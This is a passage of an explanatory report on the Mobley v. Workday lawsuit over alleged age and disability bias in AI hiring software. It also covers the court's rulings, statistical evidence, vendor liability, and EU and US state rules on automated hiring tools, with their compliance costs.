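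Workday is not the employer, so the court had to decide whether it could be liable. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", but accepted that it could be an "agent" because its customers had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it (summarised in Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). It also dismissed the claims that Workday meant to discriminate. The remaining claims concern disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disproportionately excludes a protected group.

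In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people aged 40 or over can join. The legal standard at that stage was lenient, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday had objected that it doesn't reject anyone, but Lin reasoned that a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). More than 15,000 people have since joined.

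The 2026 rulings mostly went against Workday. On 6 March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims by job applicants as well as employees. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held the opposite. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

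An order of 22 June extended the possible reach of California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Lin allowed claims under the state's employment law because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from its California headquarters. A vendor based there could therefore be liable for its own conduct even if the applicant and the job are elsewhere. Lin also allowed a claim that the software can treat signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability. But Lin removed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

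On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this and says its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny summarises. In one, it opposed the proposed classes, saying they would cover millions of applicants over six years. It argued that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's responsibility only job by job. In the other, it asked Lin to break up the age collective, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the people who joined. It added that the plaintiffs' expert had declined to give an opinion on causation and had not analysed age, because the data the two sides exchanged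 did not include it.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Courts look more closely at a collective after the two sides exchange evidence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so the 2025 ruling does not settle the outcome. If Workday wins, the age claims would have to continue as individual suits, and few people could afford a statistical expert for a single lost job. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

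The public evidence is weak on both sides. Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, so their accounts would look alike even if the features made rejection more common.

A hundred rejections do not prove much either, because their likelihood depends on how competitive the jobs are. If only one applicant in 200 succeeds, an average applicant has a 61% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. That would be very unlikely at the average rate for Workday's customers, which received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Better evidence would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications advance for the same job,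 at employers that use the features. Nobody can make that comparison without knowing applicants' ages.

Making vendors liable could be efficient when the fault is in their software. Workday has more than 11,500 customers and could correct a faulty model once for all of them, whereas a small employer may be unable to detect the fault. The case for vendor liability is weaker when the problem comes from an employer's settings, such as a filter for career gaps. A vendor that had to pay for those mistakes might remove useful options or raise its prices.

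### European and state rules

The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Suppliers will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep records and design the tools so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to tell candidates that they are using such a tool and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on software that infers emotions at work has applied since February 2025 and is relevant to video interviews.

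In the United States, the rules vary by state:

- **California** has applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated hiring systems since October 2025, and employers must keep the related records for four years.
- **Illinois** has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to notify applicants.
- **Connecticut** has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, but employers were already responsible for the selection methods they chose, so it may change little.
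- **Colorado** passed a law in 2024 that requires "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI. The state postponed it once, and in March 2026 HR Dive gave the end of June as the new start date.

Employers should check the current effective dates of the European and Colorado rules before planning around them. Repeated postponement is expensive for firms that have already prepared, and it benefits those that waited.

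### Could compliance discourage useful tools?

Employers argue that such duties may lead them to give up software that helps them hire. The argument is strongest for small firms, because much of the cost is the same however many people they hire. In the earlier example with 14 applicants, cheaper screening saved the employer $350 per vacancy. If an audit, notices and legal advice cost $20,000 a year, an employer needs at least 58 such vacancies a year to cover that cost. A wholesaler with five would drop the tool, while a hospital chain with 1,000 would pay $20 per vacancy to comply.

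A vendor could commission one audit for 100 clients, each of which would pay $200 and recover it with the first vacancy. But a pooled audit like this can hide a gap in a particular job. A reasonable compromise might be for the vendor to test each job with enough applicants on its own and pool only the rest.

There is little evidence on whether compliance costs deter employers from using useful tools. New York is a poor test because so few employers appear to have paid for an audit. LinkedIn's trial found no loss of recruiter activity, but it measured the effect of one technical change, not the cost of legal duties. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei catalogued tests usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together, so the trade-offs within the software are also poorly measured.

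The loss would also depend on what the employer did next. An employer that gave up an accurate ranker and went back to skimming résumés might make worse hires and treat applicants no more fairly, while one that dropped a filter rejecting everyone with a career gap might gain good applicants. A study could compare how many employers switch on screening features in New York City and in similar cities nearby, before and after New York begins to enforce its law more strictly. Vendors already have records of which features employers switch on, but researchers would also need to know how many vacancies those employers filled.
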